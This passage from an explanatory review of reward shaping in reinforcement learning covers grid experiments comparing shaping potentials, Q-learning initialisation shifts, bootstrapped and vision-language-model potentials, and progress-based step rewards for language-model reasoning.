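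This part of the training measures only the recorded route, which may be a detour. To find shortcuts, a second part compares V(s, g) with γⁿ times the value of the state n steps later in the recording, and corrects estimates that are too low more strongly than ones that are too high. The program can then join one recording that leads from A to B with another that leads from B to C, even if no robot ever went from A to C. Removing either part made the results worse.

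Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) designed the benchmark *OGBench* partly to test whether methods can join recordings in this way. It has 85 sets of recordings from eight types of environment, and its longest humanoid maze takes about 3,000 steps. For each type, they aimed to include at least one task on which the best existing method succeeded in 20 to 30 per cent of attempts.

Progress since then has been uneven. Jeon and Lee raised the best average score on the five hardest long tasks from 55 to 64. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) reports that, across 20 tasks, its method was competitive with the strongest methods for long routes and did best on the harder tasks that require joining recordings. Hyeon and colleagues' results show that tasks with several cubes are still hard. Much of this work also assumes that actions have predictable results. The OGBench paper points out that methods that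 make this assumption become too optimistic when chance plays a part, as with the unreliable button.

### Walls, lava and four kinds of reward

Shaping can give the agent feedback before its first success, and Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested how much this helps. They fixed their main comparisons and statistical tests before running the experiment. Their agent had no memory, saw only a window of 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 cells, and learned with PPO, a common algorithm that changes a policy in small steps.

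The agent had to cross a 9 × 9 grid from one corner to the other. The way was blocked by a wall in one task and a line of lava in the other, each with a single opening. Stepping into the lava ended the episode with no reward. The map changed in every episode, and episodes lasted at most 324 steps. Each combination of task, view and reward had ten runs of 3 million training steps each.

They compared the task's own reward with two potentials, the negative of the straight-line distance to the goal and the negative of the shortest path length, and with a bonus for reducing the straight-line distance that carried no penalty for increasing it. The table gives the success rate averaged over all of training, from 0 to 1. The number in brackets is how many of the ten runs had a final success rate below 10 per cent.

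| Task and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential | One-sided bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 0.89 (0) | 0.90 (0) | 0.88 (0) | 0.00 (10) |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | 0.94 (0) | 0.82 (0) | 0.65 (3) | not tested |
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 0.56 (1) | 0.45 (3) | 0.84 (0) | 0.00 (10) |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 0.44 (2) | 0.45 (1) | 0.79 (0) | not tested |

In the lava task, the shortest-path potential outperformed no shaping by 0.27 with the larger view (95 per cent interval 0.09 to 0.48) and by 0.35 with the smaller one (0.18 to 0.54). The larger-view result is borderline, with a corrected p-value of 0.0499. The shortest-path potential also outperformed the straight-line potential, by 0.39 and 0.34 respectively. Without shaping, the agents' main problem was finding the opening. With the larger view, the agent had not yet crossed the lava line in 88 per cent of the episodes that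 ran out of time. The shortest path leads through the opening, which the straight line usually misses.

In the wall task, agents already did well without shaping, so a potential could not help much. With the smaller view, the straight-line potential made learning reliably slower, by 0.12.

No agent learned with the one-sided bonus. Going back and forth between two cells takes six actions, because the agent has to turn round. Repeating this forever can give a discounted return of about 2.0, comparable to the return for reaching the goal. In test episodes, almost every agent trained with this bonus went round in a loop.

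### More deaths and unexplained loops

Shaping also made the agents step into lava more often early in training. With the larger view, 22.5 per cent of episodes in the first 500,000 steps ended in lava without shaping, 28.9 per cent with the shortest-path potential and 53.3 per cent with the straight-line potential. With the smaller view, the figures were 18.7, 43.0 and 58.2 per cent. Khabibullaev and Dandekar treat this comparison as exploratory because they hadn't specified it in advance.

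They had predicted the increase from the rule that final states have a potential of 0. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential gives a reward of about 0.5 for stepping into lava and at most about 0.12 for stepping towards the goal. The one-sided bonus led to a death rate of only 7.7 per cent, presumably because the agents kept moving back and forth at a safe distance from the lava.

With the shortest-path potential and the smaller view, three of the ten runs in the wall task never learned and got stuck in loops. In these runs, the agent received more total reward before discounting when an episode ran out of time (2.51 to 2.77) than when it reached the goal (2.11 to 2.14). Because the potential was negative, the agent received a small reward even for standing still.

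This looked like the explanation, so Khabibullaev and Dandekar raised the potential by 1, which turned the reward into a small penalty. Two of ten runs still never learned, and loops were about as common as before. The cause remains unknown. One possibility is that the part of the agent that estimates values has to learn the old value minus the potential, which is hard when the potential depends on walls the agent can't see.

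### The best policy and the route to it

The theorem compares total returns over whole episodes, but a learning agent changes its policy after only a few rewards. The new policy determines which states the agent visits next. Two reward functions with the same best policy can therefore lead to very different experience, and training may end before the agent has corrected its early mistakes.

Müller and Kudenko (2025) show in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that even a perfect potential can fail to help. If we again use the values under the best policy as the potential on our line, every right step has a total reward of 0 and a step back from cell 3 has −0.14. In Q-learning, if every table entry starts at q, the first correction raises an entry only if the reward is greater than (1 − γ)q.

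If q is 0, stepping back lowers its entry and stepping right leaves its entry at 0, so the agent quickly learns to prefer the right step. If q is −2, the limit is −0.2. The reward of −0.14 for stepping back is above this limit, so the program raises the entry for the wrong step and the agent tends to repeat it. If q is 1, the limit is 0.1 and the entry for even the right step falls, so the agent keeps turning to actions it has tried less often. On a 25 × 25 grid with such a potential, Müller and Kudenko found that learning was fast when the table started at 0. When it started at −1 or 1, the agent didn't find the best policy within 100,000 steps.

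A constant shift of the potential can correct the mismatch. If q is −2, we can add 2 to the potential of every cell that doesn't end the episode. This lowers the reward for each ordinary step by 0.2, so the first corrections go in the same direction as if the table had started at 0. In general, the matching shift is

(b / (γ − 1)), where b = (1 − γ)q − r

and r is the task's reward for an ordinary step.

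Müller and Kudenko also show that using negative distance as a potential can reward an agent for moving away from its target. On a long line with a discount factor of 0.9, an agent 20 cells from the target gets a reward of 0.9 × (−21) + 20 = 1.1 for a step away from it. They avoid this with a positive potential that grows by a fixed factor with each step of progress. If the factor is 1.2, then at any distance, a step closer from a state with potential Φ gives a reward of (0.9 × 1.2 − 1)Φ = 0.08Φ, and a step back gives −0.25Φ.

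They tested shifts on a grid with three different starting values for the table. When the only reward was a 1 for reaching the goal, the agent learned the best route within 250,000 steps only if the shift matched the starting value. When every step gave a reward of -1, runs with the matching shift either learned very quickly or didn't learn at all. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a table of zeros, the matching shift lowers the potential by 20. The program treated the state in which time ran out as final, with a potential of 0, so the agent got a large reward for reaching it. Some agents kept going back to the place where an earlier episode had been cut off.

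The method also worked on two standard tasks with neural networks. In Mountain Car, where a car must build up speed to climb a hill, the matching shift gave the best results. In Cart Pole, where a cart must keep a pole upright, any shift that lowered the reward for each step or left it unchanged helped, while shifts that raised it ruined learning. But a shift didn't stop the loops in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiment, which used a different algorithm that also rescaled the rewards.

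### An agent that supplies its own potential

A designer who doesn't know a good potential can let the program use its own value estimates. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) set the potential to η times the current estimate, where η controls the strength of the shaping. They tested this on 40 Atari games with five runs per setting. Scores rose by more than 10 per cent in 21 games and more than doubled in five of these, but fell in six others.

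These figures probably overstate the method's benefit. For each game, the researchers chose the best of six values of η, while the version without shaping had only one setting. With so few runs, chance alone would make the best of six look good.

Their proof of convergence also doesn't cover the strengths that worked. It requires the strength, η, to be less than (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.005 for the discount factor they used (γ = 0.99). The best strength across all games was about 2, roughly 400 times that limit.

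The potential contains only what the program has already learned, so it isn't obvious why this shaping should help. Before the first success, the potential usually contains nothing useful, so it can't shorten the wait for that success. Adamczyk and colleagues show that for a simple method of learning state values, their shaping is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η and dividing the rewards by the same number. The programs that played Atari were more complicated, but some of their gain may still come from learning in larger steps.

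### A potential from a vision-language model

A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, can supply knowledge that the agent doesn't have. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) gave such a model a short description of the goal and pairs of images, and asked which image in each pair was closer to the goal. They used the answers to train a potential between 0 and 0.9. The goal reward was 1, so reaching the goal was always worth more than the potential the agent gave up.

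The experiments used fairly small models and seven simulated tasks in which a robot arm had to do things like press a button or open a microwave. With only the task reward, runs that reached the goal by chance soon learned the best policy, but many others never reached it and earned no reward throughout training. The new potential sped up learning on average in every task, though less reliably in the more realistic kitchen scenes. In the button task, it worked better than a detailed, hand-designed reward.

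The model's answers were often wrong. It was right 75.3 per cent of the time for the microwave and 59.4 per cent for the button, but only 47.7 per cent for opening a drawer and 48.5 per cent for opening a door. Always choosing the same image would be right 49.5 per cent of the time. In the tasks outside the kitchen, the model chose the second image at least 80 per cent of the time, whichever order the images were in. Shaping helped only slightly with the drawer and the door.

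An earlier method used such answers directly as a reward. When the researchers added this reward to the task's own reward, it helped in some tasks but interfered with learning in three others, including the button task. Errors in a potential are less harmful because they don't change which policy is best.

Müller and Kudenko tested how accurate the answers need to be by replacing the model with a program that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate. Accuracy of 60 per cent was enough for a clear benefit in the door task. When every answer was wrong, the agents started badly but still learned, and eventually overtook those without shaping. So the potential must have helped in some way other than pointing towards the goal, perhaps by making the robot move around more.

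### Rewarding steps in a chain of reasoning

A language model that solves a mathematics problem in many steps has the same difficulty as the agent on the line, if it learns only whether its final answer is correct. It could get a reward for each step, but someone has to decide what a good step is worth. Setlur and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, propose that the reward should be the change in the probability of eventually reaching a correct answer:

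r_t = p_t − p_{t−1}

Here p_t is the probability of success after t steps. Suppose it starts at 0.3, rises to 0.6 when the model has a good idea, falls to 0.2 after a mistake, rises to 0.5 when the model corrects the mistake, and ends at 1. The rewards are 0.3, −0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, which add up to 0.7.

This reward is a difference in potential, where the potential is the probability of success. Without discounting, the rewards sum to the final result (1 or 0) minus the starting probability, which depends only on the problem. A model therefore can't gain by making a mistake and then correcting it. But this holds only if all the rewards come from one consistent set of probabilities. A learned program that predicts each change separately might reward the correction more than it penalized the mistake.

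The probability also depends on which model finishes the solution. If the model being trained never solves the problem, its probability of success is 0 after every step, and so is every reward. If a very strong model finishes it instead, that model may succeed from any starting point, in which case every reward is again 0. Setlur and colleagues argue that a separate model, which they call a *prover*, should finish the solutions, and they work out which provers are suitable.

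Programs trained to predict this progress then guided a search through possible solutions. The search was more than 8 per cent more accurate than one guided by predictions of the final result alone, and it used computation 1.5 to 5 times more efficiently.

Measuring the probabilities takes many attempts. If the true probability is 0.5, 100 attempts from the same point give an estimate with a typical error of 0.05, and the difference between two such estimates has a typical error of 0.07. A 20-step solution would need 2,100 attempts, and the program could still miss a step that improved the chances by 0.05. Some later methods avoid these repeated attempts by deriving step rewards from a model trained only to judge final answers.

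*Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) argues that robots generally can't use rewards based on measured probabilities of success. A language model can restart from any half-finished solution because the solution is only text, but a robot that has just dropped a cup can't return to the moment before and try again a hundred times to measure its chance of success. The paper proposes a different form of step reward for robots and reports that it worked better on them than the forms developed for language models.
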